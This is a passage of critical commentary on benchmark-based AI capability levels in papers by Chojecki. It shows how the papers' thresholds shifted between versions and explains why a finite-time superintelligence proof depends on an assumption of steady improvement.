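An author can move numerical gates too. Sixteen days later, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) made sustained self-improvement across many kinds of test the mark of level 4. Previously, a week of self-improvement in one field had been part of the gate to level 2. The paper also changed the measure of improvement from gain per unit of resources to gain per unit of time. If an agent's budget doubles and it improves twice as fast, its score stays the same on the first measure and doubles on the second. The first measure could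 therefore show whether each step took fewer resources than the last, while the second couldn't separate that from the effect of a larger budget.

An optional rule in the first paper would require each level to cut a system's shortfall from a perfect score by the same factor. With a factor of about 2.7, a system at 0.50 would need 0.82 for the next level and 0.93 for the one after. The steps would be equal on the scale by definition, however hard each one was to achieve.

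Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system will become superintelligent in a finite time, but the proof depends heavily on his assumptions. One is that any ability still below its threshold keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. Suppose memory has to rise from 0.70 to 0.85 and gains at least 0.01 for every $1 million spent. It will reach 0.85 for $15 million or less. If memory instead levels off at 0.80 however much the agent spends, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.
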